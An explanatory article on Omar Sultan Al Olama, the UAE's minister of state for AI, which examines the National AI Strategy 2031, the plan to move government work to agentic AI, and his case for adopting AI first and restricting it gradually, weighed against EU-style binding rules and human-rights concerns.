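# Omar Sultan Al Olama: the UAE's AI minister and his part in global AI governance

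## The minister's post and the UAE's National AI Strategy 2031

Omar Sultan Al Olama is a government minister in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), where he holds the title Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, Digital Economy and Remote Work Applications. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the country's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, appointed him in October 2017, when no other government had a minister for artificial intelligence (AI). His office wrote the National AI Strategy 2031, a federal plan to make the UAE one of the leading countries in AI by that year. Since June 2026 he has also led a new federal authority for AI and data. He has taken part in the international debate on how to govern AI, including as a member of the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, formed in October 2023.

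### The post and how it grew

A minister of state in the UAE is a cabinet member with a specific brief who usually does not head a full ministry. Al Olama had his own AI Office, but other ministers, the governments of the emirates and private companies ran most of the hospitals, ports and power plants that might use AI. In his foreword to the UAE government's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031*, he wrote that a new minister's job was to "orchestrate the vision set by the leadership". The AI Office's tasks in the strategy fit that description. It brokers partnerships with companies and universities, helps other ministries use AI in their projects, trains officials and pays for some trials, such as an algorithm that looks for tuberculosis in X-rays. The strategy does not give the minister power to order another ministry to adopt a system, or to license or fine a company.

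Al Olama's responsibilities have grown twice, according to his official UAE Cabinet biography, *His Excellency Omar bin Sultan Al Olama*. In July 2020 his ministerial brief expanded to include the digital economy and remote work. In 2023 he also became Director General of the Prime Minister's Office, which sits within the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs. Although this second job is not formally related to AI, it may have increased his influence more than the longer title did, because a minister without a large department depends on access to the people who can instruct other departments.

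Reports from 2026 give his title in different forms. When he spoke in San Francisco that September, Al Bayan's *الإمارات تشارك تجربتها في تطوير الجيل الجديد من العمل الحكومي* (2026), a state news agency report in a Dubai newspaper, used "Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence", while *UAE AI minister* (Stan, 2026) used the full title. The short form is an abbreviation, not a change of post, because *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) still used the full title on 27 November 2026.

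He holds several other positions related to AI. He chairs the UAE's Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain Council, which oversees the national strategy, and is vice-chair of the federal committee for the government's digital transformation. In Dubai, he is deputy managing director of the Dubai Future Foundation, a government body that runs technology programmes, and vice-chair of the World Government Summit, an annual meeting of governments and companies. He also sits on the advisory board of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi.

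### What the strategy contains

The UAE has two AI strategy documents with similar names. The government launched the first plan in October 2017, the month of Al Olama's appointment. The UAE government's *UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* describes this plan as having five themes. The OECD's *UAE National Strategy for AI* (2025), an entry in an international register of AI policies, dates the announcement of the 2031 vision to the same month. The full 2031 strategy came later and has no publication date, but it describes events from the summer and autumn of 2018 and refers to the 2019 World Government Summit as upcoming, so the government probably finished it around the end of 2018. The Cabinet approved it in April 2019, as Gulf News reported at the time.

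The strategy has eight objectives:

1. Build a reputation as a destination for AI. The main tool is a national brand, "UAI", with a seal of approval for safe and ethical AI at four levels: public sector, private sector, institution and product.
2. Strengthen the priority sectors by putting AI to work in them, through pilot projects that the government funds or brokers.
3. Develop an "ecosystem" for AI companies, with a network of experts, a start-up accelerator and incentives for foreign firms to open offices or share technology.
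4. Adopt AI in government services. The AI and Blockchain Council identifies where AI could help and what infrastructure it would need.
5. Attract and train people for the jobs that AI makes possible.
6. Bring in research capability. The plans include a "virtual" national institute to link existing researchers, paid visits by leading scientists and an open library in English and Arabic.
7. Provide data and infrastructure. The government admitted to being far behind here: it had released 537 open datasets, against 1,280 in Turkey and more than 10,000 in Canada.
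8. Ensure strong governance and effective regulation, through a review of national rules and work towards an international panel on AI modelled on the one for climate change.

The AI Office later issued a charter on the development and use of AI, covering safety and privacy among other matters. Fast Company Middle East's *UAE launches AI charter to lead in artificial intelligence by 2031* linked the charter to the strategy. Al Olama's view of regulation is roughly that governments should adopt AI first and restrict it later.

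The strategy's five priority sectors are resources and energy, logistics and transport, tourism and hospitality, healthcare, and cybersecurity. The government expected the largest gains in finance, resources, construction and retail, but of these only resources became a priority. It wanted sectors where the country already had something unusual to offer, such as its ports and airports, or where it saw a small opening, as in the treatment of rare diseases. It included tourism partly because of a possible gain of AED 136 billion in services and trade, a much wider category than hotels and travel, reasoning that AI tools for tourists would spread to other customer services.

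Officials repeatedly cite an economic target of "up to AED 335 billion" in extra growth, about $91 billion. The strategy team used the national accounts to estimate how much more each industry would produce if it automated everything that the technology of the time could automate, then added the industries up to get 26% more output. The figure is therefore an upper limit with no date attached, because it assumes full automation in every industry, which no country has come near. The consultancy PwC forecast that AI would add a similar amount, AED 353 billion, to the economy by 2030, but the government itself remarked that the similarity is almost a coincidence. AED 335 billion is 26% of an economy of roughly AED 1.3 trillion, whereas PwC's figure is 13.6% of one about twice as large, so PwC expected about half the proportional effect. The strategy also contains no method for working out in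 2031 how much of the country's growth came from AI, and without one nobody will be able to tell whether the UAE met the target.

The AI and Blockchain Council, with members from every emirate, oversees the strategy, but the work falls to many federal and local bodies.

### From an objective to a training programme

Objective 5, on training, is the easiest to trace from the strategy's text to measurable results. The government adopted it because automation might affect its own workforce. About 70% of employed Emiratis worked in the public sector, and a McKinsey study for the 2018 World Government Summit had estimated that automation might affect almost 300,000 jobs in administration, support and government, about 125,000 of them held by UAE nationals. In a 2016 survey, 54% of Emirati workers named administration as their ideal future role. The government cautioned that such estimates rest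 on American job descriptions and might not fit the UAE.

In 2018, more than 5,000 residents took a summer course in the fundamentals of AI. That year Al Olama also announced a plan to give extra training to 2,000 students a year, a third of the country's science and engineering graduates. From the last quarter of 2018, the AI Office offered government employees advanced courses that required a project connected with their own job. It aimed to train every director-general and minister.

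The Cabinet has since decided on a successor to those courses, a programme to train more than 80,000 federal employees in agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. The figure is the size of the programme, not the number of people who have finished it, though some accounts treat the training as done. Al Bayan in September 2026 listed the training of 80,000 employees among the country's efforts so far. Two months later, Ata (2026), in *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*, reported that the government had only just signed up companies to help with the teaching, including Microsoft, Google Cloud and the Abu Dhabi data firm Presight, and that the programme "aims to equip" more than 80,000 people. Gokulan likewise listed the 80,000 among the targets of a strategy that the Cabinet approved in late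 November.

The firmest result under this objective is therefore the 5,000 participants of 2018. That figure is the government's own count of attendance, and it does not measure how much the participants learned or whether they later used it.

### Who else holds power over AI

In June 2026 Al Olama's position changed more than at any time since 2017. Sheikh Mohammed announced a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data, led by Al Olama and reporting directly to the Cabinet. According to Ata (2026), in *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda*, it merges the AI Office with the digital-government arm of the telecommunications regulator and the Emirates Data Office. The authority develops legislation on AI and data, runs the government's data platforms, oversees the design of digital services and is responsible for aligning federal and local bodies. Al Olama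 had mostly coordinated other people's work, but he now has an agency that does some of it. The question of what the AI Office can do on its own is therefore largely moot.

Even at the federal level, though, he shares responsibility for AI with other officials. A national committee chaired by Mohammad Al Gergawi, the Minister of Cabinet Affairs, is in charge of the largest project of 2026, the move to agentic AI in government. The authority coordinates the policies behind the project, and the federal human resources authority, headed by Ohood Al Roumi, another minister of state, helps with the training.

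Each emirate has its own government, and Abu Dhabi's matters most for AI because the emirate is the capital and the richest in oil. It set up an Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council in January 2024 under Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs G42, the country's best-known AI company, and MGX, a state-backed fund that invests in AI. These bodies have the money and computing projects that the federal strategy aimed to attract but could not guarantee.

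The partnership that the United States and the UAE announced in May 2025, during President Donald Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, shows the division of labour. Its central project was a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in the emirate, which G42 was to build and American companies were to help operate. The UAE undertook to keep American technology from being diverted elsewhere. Such a project depends on land, energy, money and US export licences for chips, none of which a minister of state for AI controls.

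Abu Dhabi also deals directly with AI companies. In November 2026 its crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the two sides signed agreements on government services and education, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026). Dubai has its own programme, and The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026) described a plan to assess hundreds of possible uses across 33 government entities. Al Olama is closer to the Dubai programme because the Dubai Future Foundation runs it.

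Al Olama's responsibilities are federal. They cover draft laws, digital services, the rules for government data and keeping the seven emirates broadly aligned. He also explains the UAE's AI policy abroad, so foreign audiences can easily overestimate how much of it he controls.

### Half the government in two years

Sheikh Mohammed announced in April 2026 that the UAE would move 50% of its government's sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) reported that more than 100 federal officials attended a workshop in August to start the strategic part of the work, which covers policy, foresight and government performance. In November the Cabinet approved a detailed strategy. Two days later the government named the first 17 partners in FedAI, a shared platform where its departments can get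 AI models and tools.

According to Gokulan, besides training 80,000 employees, the government wants its November strategy to cut the time it needs to complete operations and develop strategies by at least half, improve the quality and accuracy of its output by 90%, and keep at least 90% of its agentic systems on secure government infrastructure.

These announcements of a workshop, a Cabinet decision and a list of suppliers are what one would expect eight months into a two-year plan. They are evidence that the plan is moving, but they do not show how much of the government now runs on agents. The headline target is also ambiguous. ANI reported it as half of "operations, services, and tasks" and Gokulan as half of "sectors, services and processes", and a task is much smaller than a sector. If a department counts as converted once an agent handles one step of a procedure, the government could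 reach 50% with little change in how it works. If an agent must run the procedure from start to finish, two years is very short. The 90% improvement in quality also means little without a measure of quality today. An outside audit with a published counting rule would resolve much of this ambiguity.

### First place in Microsoft's ranking

Microsoft, a source outside the government, estimates the share of each country's people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. It has ranked the UAE first in each of its recent editions. The figures below for late 2025 and early 2026 come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and those for the second quarter come from a report on the following edition by the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

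| Period | UAE | Singapore (second) | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 64.0% | 60.9% | 16.3% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 70.1% | 63.4% | 17.8% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 73.3% | 64.3% | 18.8% |

According to Microsoft (2026), the UAE's share was 59.4% earlier in 2025. It rose by about 14 percentage points in roughly a year, and the UAE's lead over Singapore grew from three points to nine. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, ranked 21st in the first quarter of 2026 with 31.3%.

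Microsoft estimates AI use from anonymised data on activity on its own platforms, not from surveys. It scales this data up to the whole population, correcting for the market shares of operating systems and devices, internet access and population size. If people with a Windows computer use AI more than people who have only a phone, and the corrections miss part of the difference, the estimate will be too high. That could matter in the UAE, which has many low-paid migrant workers, though only a large error would remove a nine-point lead. Microsoft concedes that its metric is imperfect but calls it the strongest available for comparing countries.

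The ranking can count someone who occasionally tries a chatbot as a user, just like someone who works with one all day. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that the activity threshold applies to a person's overall tracked activity, not to time spent on AI tools. The ranking doesn't measure what people use AI for or whether they benefit from it, and it covers only individuals, so it isn't evidence about the agentic-government target. It also can't show that the strategy caused the UAE's result. The country's wealth, young population and good connectivity could also help explain it, and Singapore, which shares some of those traits, ranks second.

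Microsoft does its own counting, independently of the UAE government, but it has an interest in the UAE as one of the nine companies that help to train federal staff. The ranking is still better evidence than anything the government has published about its own progress. It supports the fairly narrow claim that a larger share of people use generative AI at least occasionally in the UAE than anywhere else in the ranking.

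### The loss of data centres in 2026

Objective 7 of the strategy treated infrastructure as a matter of open data, privacy and secure storage, and the government had digital threats in mind. The war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began on 28 February 2026, added a physical threat. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said that his company had two data centres in the UAE through Amazon, used for backup and recovery, and lost both on the first day. Its staff recovered what they could and opened a backup site outside the country. Stan reported that, six months after the strikes, Amazon Web Services announced that it could not restore one of its zones in the UAE or its region in Bahrain.

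Benioff told the story on 15 September 2026 at Dreamforce, his company's conference in San Francisco, with Al Olama beside him. Al Olama replied that data centres had become critical infrastructure and a target. "Unfortunately they're more important than bridges," he said, and more important than roads and tunnels, because people's whole lives are on their devices. He announced that the UAE would change its requirements for data centres and stop promoting their locations.

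New requirements could help a good deal, depending on what they contain. Both of Salesforce's sites in the country failed on the same day, and a rule that operators keep copies far apart or abroad would address that problem. Keeping locations secret is a weaker defence. The locations of existing sites are already known, and an enemy state could find a new one without a public announcement, since a large data centre has its own substation and cooling plant and is visible from the air.

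The policy is also in tension with the strategy's first objective. For years the UAE has promoted itself as the place to build AI, partly by pointing to its large, visible data centres. Investors will now want to know how well the country can protect those centres, and it will have to persuade them while disclosing less. The government also has a stake in this protection, because under the November strategy at least 90% of its agentic systems will run on secure government infrastructure, and by 2028 half of its operations are meant to depend on those systems.

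## When and how to regulate AI

Al Olama thinks governments should adopt a new technology first and limit it step by step if it causes harm. He gave his fullest account of this approach, gradual restriction, on a panel at an AI summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. He spoke alongside Costa Rica's science minister and a White House adviser, and Digital Watch's *Conversation* (2026) has a transcript.

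### The argument in New Delhi

Al Olama argued that governments know little about AI. He said no country would get regulation right "from the get-go" and that many rules had already come and gone. The UAE therefore talks closely with companies and other governments, and adds rules gradually instead of swinging between extremes.

"For countries of our size, we can't bully large companies," he said, so the UAE has to cooperate with them. He said it also tries to keep its rules compatible with those of other states, naming India and the United States.

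The argument from ignorance is weaker than it looks. It supports rules that are easy to change, but a government that cannot predict harm could also start with strict rules and relax them later, as regulators do with new medicines. The choice depends on whether rules that are too strict or too loose would do more harm. The argument from size is better. A company can afford to leave a market of fewer than ten million people, so a small state that writes unusual rules may go without the product.

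Nobody on the panel defended binding rules in advance. Paula Bogantes Zamora, the Costa Rican minister, wanted countries like hers to innovate first and regulate later. She noted that five technology companies had spent over $200 billion on innovation in a year, twice her country's GDP. Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser, wanted predictable rules on children, intellectual property and bias, instead of separate rules written by each of the 50 American states.

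### ChatGPT in Italy and the UAE

Al Olama's first example was ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. A European country, which he declined to name, banned the chatbot. He said that in the same month the UAE Cabinet decided to get as many people as possible to use it, because the Cabinet expected it to do more good than harm.

The European country was almost certainly Italy, and the two governments differed less than he suggested. The UAE Cabinet discussed ChatGPT on 6 February 2023 (Gulf Today, 2023), several weeks before the Italian ban. According to Khaleej Times' *Sheikh Mohammed asks for study on ChatGPT*, the Cabinet asked for a study of how the government could use such tools safely and how they would affect education, health and the media. It also approved standards for the safe use of AI in government work. The encouragement came on 30 April, with a guide to generative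 AI that showed 100 ways to use it, according to The National's *UAE launches guide on adopting AI technology in key sectors* (2023). The Cabinet was more careful than his account implies, which makes its policy easier to defend.

Italy's ban on ChatGPT was also milder than the word suggests. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine* recounts that the Italian data protection authority issued a temporary emergency order on 30 March 2023, ten days after a data breach at OpenAI. The authority was also concerned about transparency, age checks and the legal basis for using people's data. OpenAI suspended access in Italy and negotiated. Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT was back on 28 April, after the company met the regulator's conditions.

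The order therefore led to changes in about four weeks. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reported that OpenAI gave people more information and rights, and extended some of the information to users outside Europe. People in the UAE may have benefited from a ban that their minister uses as a cautionary tale. A small country can sensibly leave the bargaining to larger regulators, but this approach works only if one of them acts early.

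The later history of the case supports Al Olama's argument better. The Italian authority later fined OpenAI €15 million, and the Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court ruled only on jurisdiction and never examined whether OpenAI had broken the rules. The annulment is an example of a government having to retreat after acting, but it does not show whether the original concerns were sound.

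### Social media after 15 years

His second example was social media. He said governments had had 15 years of it, and now the only answer anyone could offer was to restrict it. In his view, they would have avoided this extreme measure if they had assessed social media constantly and added small restrictions "slowly but continuously".

Four months later the UAE took the extreme measure itself. On 17 June 2026 the Cabinet issued Resolution No. 106, which bars children under 15 from having personal social media accounts. Baker McKenzie's *United Arab Emirates* describes it as a hard age limit with mandatory age verification, effective from June 2027. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UAE Announces Social Media Ban for under-15s* reported that platforms must disable accounts held by under-15s or risk being blocked. Australia had begun a similar ban for under-16s the previous December, and Britain announced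 its own in the same week as the UAE.

The ban supports his diagnosis but counts against his remedy. The UAE had the same 15 years as everyone else, and it too ended with a hard limit. One likely reason is that restricting a technology gets harder as it spreads. Users build habits around it, companies build businesses on it, and each small rule meets more resistance than it would have a few years earlier. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in 1980. He argued that a technology's harms are hard to foresee while it is still easy to change, and that by the time they are clear, changing it is hard.

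The threat to block platforms is also hard to reconcile with the claim that a small country cannot bully large companies. But the UAE had help from larger countries, which had already made companies develop age checks, so complying in the UAE costs them little extra. This illustrates his case for compatible rules fairly well.

### Earlier arguments

Although Al Olama has at times stressed patience, he said in October 2023 that his biggest fear was governments taking too long. "Can we wait 20 years to govern AI?" he asked, and answered that by then it would probably be too late, according to Cabral (2023), in *'Big catastrophe' looms if it takes too long to regulate AI*. In the same speech he said it was impossible to govern AI in general, because a self-driving car and a language model need very different rules. Together, these remarks favour early rules for particular uses rather than a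 general law on AI.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, Al Olama argued that officials should learn about AI before they regulate it. GZERO Media's *Understand AI first, then regulate, urges UAE AI minister* quotes his complaint that "certain players" were approaching the subject "with ignorance". He also said that countries could not regulate AI in isolation. Learning about AI first is difficult for officials because it changes quickly and much of the expertise belongs to the companies they regulate, some of which now help to train the UAE's own civil servants.

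Al Olama's best-known argument against overregulating AI is a historical comparison. *World's first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers* (Hetzner, 2023) reported that he made it at a conference in Abu Dhabi in November 2023. In his account, the Ottoman sultan Selim I rejected the printing press in 1515 because calligraphers feared for their jobs, religious scholars feared false copies of the Quran, and advisers wanted to see how it affected other societies first. He said the Middle East "banned it for 200 years" and lost its lead in learning. He compared the three fears to today's worries about jobs, misinformation and the unknown.

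Historians have serious doubts about the ban. Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, traced the story to a rumour in early modern Europe, which Ottomans took up in the nineteenth century and historians repeated in the twentieth. She wrote that the surviving sources "do not support the notion that the sultans banned printing" (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?*, 2023). According to Ayers, in *Early Muslim Printing*, Christians and Jews in Istanbul printed religious texts for 200 years before Muslims there began to print in Arabic script in the 1720s. A Christian deacon printed a book of psalms in Arabic script in Ottoman Aleppo in 1706, according to Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution*.

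Ayers did find that the authorities did not allow Muslims to print religious texts in Arabic script until after 1800. That restriction is much narrower than a ban on the press across the Middle East. If the sultans never issued a general ban, something other than regulation must explain much of the slow uptake of printing. The story still illustrates how fear of job losses can turn into pressure for a ban, but it is poor evidence that regulation made a civilisation fall behind.

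Al Olama proposed retraining workers whose jobs AI disrupts, giving AI tools to those who keep their jobs, and letting those too old to retrain retire early.

### Altman's testing ground

The idea that the UAE could serve as a testing ground for AI rules came from Sam Altman of OpenAI, who put it to Al Olama by video link at the World Government Summit in Dubai on 13 February 2024. *Sam Altman says the UAE could become a 'regulatory sandbox' for AI* (Newman, 2024) reports that Altman doubted anyone could work out good rules "in a vacuum". He wanted a contained place where people could try new systems and see what went wrong, and he thought the UAE could later lead the discussion of global rules. He also suggested holding an AI summit in the country, and Al Olama replied "Consider it done", according to *Dubai* (Khaleej Times, 2024).

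A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product under supervision before the ordinary rules exist or apply. It suits gradual restriction because the government learns from a limited trial before the whole country depends on the product. It is also safer than the approach Al Olama described for ChatGPT, which was to encourage everyone to use it at once. Altman had his own interests here, because he was then seeking Middle Eastern investors for a chip project. In the same conversation he called for global oversight of AI and compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, as Gulf News' *WGS 2024* (2024) reported.

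### Which UAE rules bind whom

In a CNBC interview that Al Bayan reported on 8 October 2026, Al Olama said that the UAE already had proactive, non-restrictive rules and that no other country had such rules. The law firm CMS's guide, *AI laws and regulation in United Arab Emirates*, lists no dedicated AI law in force or forthcoming. The rules that affect AI come from several general laws and voluntary documents.

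| Instrument | Whom it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Law on projects of a future nature (2018) | Companies that want to test new technology | Binding; offers interim licences |
| Cybercrime law (2021) | Everyone | Binding; covers unauthorised access and misuse of data |
| Personal data protection law (2021) | Organisations outside the financial free zones that process personal data | Binding, but without detailed regulations |
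| Data protection law of the Dubai International Financial Centre (2020, amended 2023) | Companies in that free zone, including users of autonomous systems | Binding and enforced |
| Child digital safety law (2025) | Digital platforms and internet providers | Binding; compliance due by January 2027 |
| Resolution on children's social media (2026) | Social media platforms | Binding from June 2027 |
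| Charter on the development and use of AI (2024) | Developers and users of AI | Voluntary principles |
| International stance on AI policy (2024) | The government, in its diplomacy | Policy |
| Dubai AI Seal | AI companies that apply for verification | Voluntary |

"Proactive" fairly describes the 2018 law, which gave companies a legal way to test products that no existing rule covered. "Not restrictive" is accurate for the AI-specific documents, mainly because they bind almost nobody, but it does not fit the ban on children's accounts. The claim that no other country has such rules is weak, since Singapore published a voluntary AI framework in 2019 and CMS notes that the UAE's own framework draws on OECD and UNESCO principles.

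The UAE's plans for writing laws may be more novel. In April 2025 it announced that it would use AI to draft and amend legislation. A government white paper from January 2026 outlines a single system linking laws, regulations and court rulings, and Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime* predicts that rules will change more often as a result. If this works, it could shorten the delay between finding a harm and limiting it, when gradual restriction is most likely to fail.

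The data protection law, though, suggests that the main delay comes after a law is drafted. Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026) pointed out that, years after the law took effect, the government had still not issued the regulations that make it workable or clearly named a body to supervise private companies. Market participants expect the new authority under Al Olama to do both. Free zones in Dubai and Abu Dhabi already have commissioners who issue decisions and impose sanctions, so the country has working models to copy.

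### The case for binding rules in advance

The European Union has chosen the opposite order. Its AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, the large systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

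The main reason to act in advance is that some harm cannot be undone. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies. If the model turns out to help people attack hospitals or design weapons, a later restriction will not stop those who already have it. Companies also know far more than governments about what their models can do, and requiring them to test their models and disclose the results narrows that gap while there is still time to delay a release.

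This reasoning now has support outside the EU. TLT (2026) reported in August that the US and British governments had access to the most advanced models before the public did, through the White House's new oversight framework and Britain's AI Security Institute. The United States, one of the two countries whose rules Al Olama called compatible with the UAE's, therefore no longer relies only on correcting problems after release.

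Al Olama has a partial answer in the EU's trouble with its own timetable. King & Spalding reported in late 2025 that some requirements would slip to February 2027, as one would expect if nobody gets regulation right at the first attempt. The EU can threaten large fines because companies want access to its roughly 450 million people. The UAE lacks that leverage, but it could ask companies for the test results they already prepare for the EU. This would take them little extra work and fit his preference for compatible rules.

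The disagreement depends on whether harms appear early enough, and remain reversible for long enough, to be corrected after release. ChatGPT's privacy problems met both conditions, and the breach, the Italian order and the changes all came within six weeks. The harms of social media built up over years and were hard to measure, so correcting them required the steady monitoring that Al Olama recommends and few governments carried out. A model that greatly helps attackers could cause damage before any monitor noticed, so gradual restriction would not deal well with that case without tests before release.

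Al Olama has moved some way towards this view. In October 2026 he said that AI must earn trust, through accountability and oversight matched to risk, before it gains broader powers to make decisions (Ibrahim, 2026, *Omar Al Olama*). That reverses the order he defended in New Delhi. The two positions are compatible if he would adopt chatbots first but require evidence that autonomous systems are trustworthy before adopting them. However, the UAE plans to move half of its government to AI agents within two years, which leaves little time to gather that evidence.

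### Who would report the harm

Gradual restriction also assumes that the government will learn about harm when it occurs. That normally requires journalists who can report it, courts that can rule against powerful institutions, and residents who can complain safely. Human-rights organisations say the UAE lacks all three.

Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates*, part of the American organisation's 2025 survey of internet freedom, gave the country 28 points out of 100. The country scored zero on self-censorship, state surveillance and the legal protection of rights by an independent judiciary. In March 2025 its Supreme Court upheld 15-year sentences for five human-rights defenders, including the blogger Ahmed Mansoor, over their online writing. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* described severe restrictions on free expression and said that the government hosts international events to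 improve its image while preventing scrutiny of its abuses.

When Al Olama called for a ban on "cyber-murders" in virtual worlds, activists criticised him, contrasting his concern with the treatment of jailed dissidents, as Middle East Eye's *Activists mock UAE minister's call to outlaw cyber-murders 'while real people suffer'* reported. The article also mentioned reports that the UAE had used spyware against critics and against the wife of the murdered journalist Jamal Khashoggi. The UAE denies this.

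Al Olama gave his fullest reply on surveillance in 2019. In Gulf News' *AI is not the answer to everything, says AI minister*, he said that the authorities had to balance privacy and national security, and that he had "no ambitions to do this for the sake of surveillance". He thought people might accept giving up a little privacy for much more safety, but that there would be "issues" if they gained no safety. In Oxford Business Group's *Omar Al Olama, Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence*, he also said that governments should concentrate on uses of AI that do not infringe human rights.

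These replies address the government's motives, but the objection is about what it knows. A test based on public acceptance works only if people can safely say no. The objection is stronger for some uses of AI than for others. A bank will complain about a faulty fraud detector, and foreign regulators will find many of the flaws in products sold worldwide. A resident misidentified by a police camera is far less free to complain, and no regulator in Rome or Brussels will come across the case. An independent body that took and published complaints, including those against the police, would meet much of the objection if people could use it without fear of prosecution.

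## How dangerous he thinks AI is

Gradual restriction is a reasonable policy if most of AI's harms are limited and reversible, and Al Olama's recent statements suggest he thinks they are. He put this most plainly in the CNBC interview of October 2026, reported in Arabic by Al Bayan, where he called the UAE's position "cautious optimism". In his view, governments tend to swing between excessive optimism and excessive pessimism, and the worldwide debate had taken a dangerous turn towards pessimism. He accepted that AI carried some risks, but said the UAE would not slow AI down or ask companies to stop.

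Speaking about recent leaks and security breaches at AI companies, he said that people greatly exaggerate AI systems' abilities and effects. He also ruled out what Al Bayan rendered as "bleak destruction". The Arabic phrase is probably a translation of the English idiom "doom and gloom", so he may have been dismissing general pessimism more than judging the chance of human extinction. Al Bayan reported no probability from him, so his view is hard to compare with those of researchers who give one.

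Many people in power share his opposition to a slowdown. In September 2026, President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction from AI, in a week when AI company staff, American lawmakers and the EU were calling for limits (Constantin, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, 2026). At Dreamforce a few days later, Altman, Benioff and Nvidia's Jensen Huang all rejected slowing down and preferred self-regulation to legal constraints (LeMagIT, *Dreamforce 2026*, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was slightly open to slowing down.

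### Companies that call themselves laboratories

Al Olama disagrees with those executives about accountability. He told CNBC that AI companies are businesses that want revenue but call themselves "laboratories", which leads people to imagine non-profits that work for the public good and have no liabilities. He concluded that the debate should be about holding the companies responsible, not about whether the technology is dangerous.

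The word "lab" is less misleading than Al Olama suggests, since companies have long run laboratories for profit. Bell Labs, for example, belonged to the telephone company AT&T. The AI companies' legal form adds to the confusion. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015, and both it and Anthropic are now public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. But that form does not protect a company from lawsuits, so his main point holds. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Benefits Warrant Accepting Some Risks* (2026) reports that Altman said that same week that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. The remark illustrates Al Olama's point, because anyone who accepts that trade will want to know who is liable for the harm.

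His conclusion is weaker, because a government cannot decide how to hold a company responsible without first judging how dangerous its product is. The maker of a faulty toaster pays for damage after a fire, while the operator of a nuclear power station needs a licence and insurance before starting it up. If the danger from AI is closer to that of a toaster, ordinary lawsuits may be enough.

The UAE would also find it awkward to lead on accountability, because it has no dedicated AI law and MGX, a state-backed Abu Dhabi fund, has invested in OpenAI.

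### Weapons and concentrated power

Al Olama does take some dangers seriously. At Dreamforce he set out red lines for AI, according to *UAE minister* (Stan, 2026). A red line is an exception to gradual restriction because it rules out a use before anyone has tried it.

Al Olama warns most often about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. On 14 October 2026, he called on the major powers to agree on rules for AI in destructive systems (Christou, 2026, *'Minimise catastrophes'*). Three years earlier, he had said that AI-powered drones could serve armed forces well but would be "a big issue" if they went wrong, according to Cabral. In an interview with IT-Online, he classed such weapons as "bad AI", which he listed with climate change and pandemics as one of humanity's three big challenges.

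The National reported, ahead of an arms fair, that Al Olama saw a pressing need for AI in defence. He worried that people who deploy a system without understanding it would cause "black swan events", meaning rare disasters that nobody planned for.

Diplomats have made slow progress on such weapons:

- In early September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a non-binding text in Geneva, which human-rights groups criticised for weakening the protection of civilians, according to OECD's *128 Countries Agree on Non-Binding Framework to Regulate Autonomous Weapons* (2026).
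- Later that month, ministers and UN officials at a forum in New York urged states to start negotiating a binding treaty in November, as Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) described.
- The November talks ended with a commitment to develop rules by 2028. Russian opposition had weakened the text, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

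The November result supports Al Olama's view that the major powers decide how far such rules go. But waiting for all of them to agree gives each one a veto. Other states signed treaties banning landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 without the United States, Russia or China, and those treaties still changed what many armies buy.

The UAE's own record is mixed. In November 2023 it was one of eight states that abstained in a UN General Assembly committee vote on a first resolution about autonomous weapons. Its state-owned arms company, EDGE, makes loitering munitions, drones that circle an area and then dive onto a target. In March 2025 Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, said the world must keep AI weapons out of the wrong hands, according to The National (2025), which is a narrower aim than limiting the weapons for everyone. Making AI companies accountable would not help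 much here either, because the buyers are governments.

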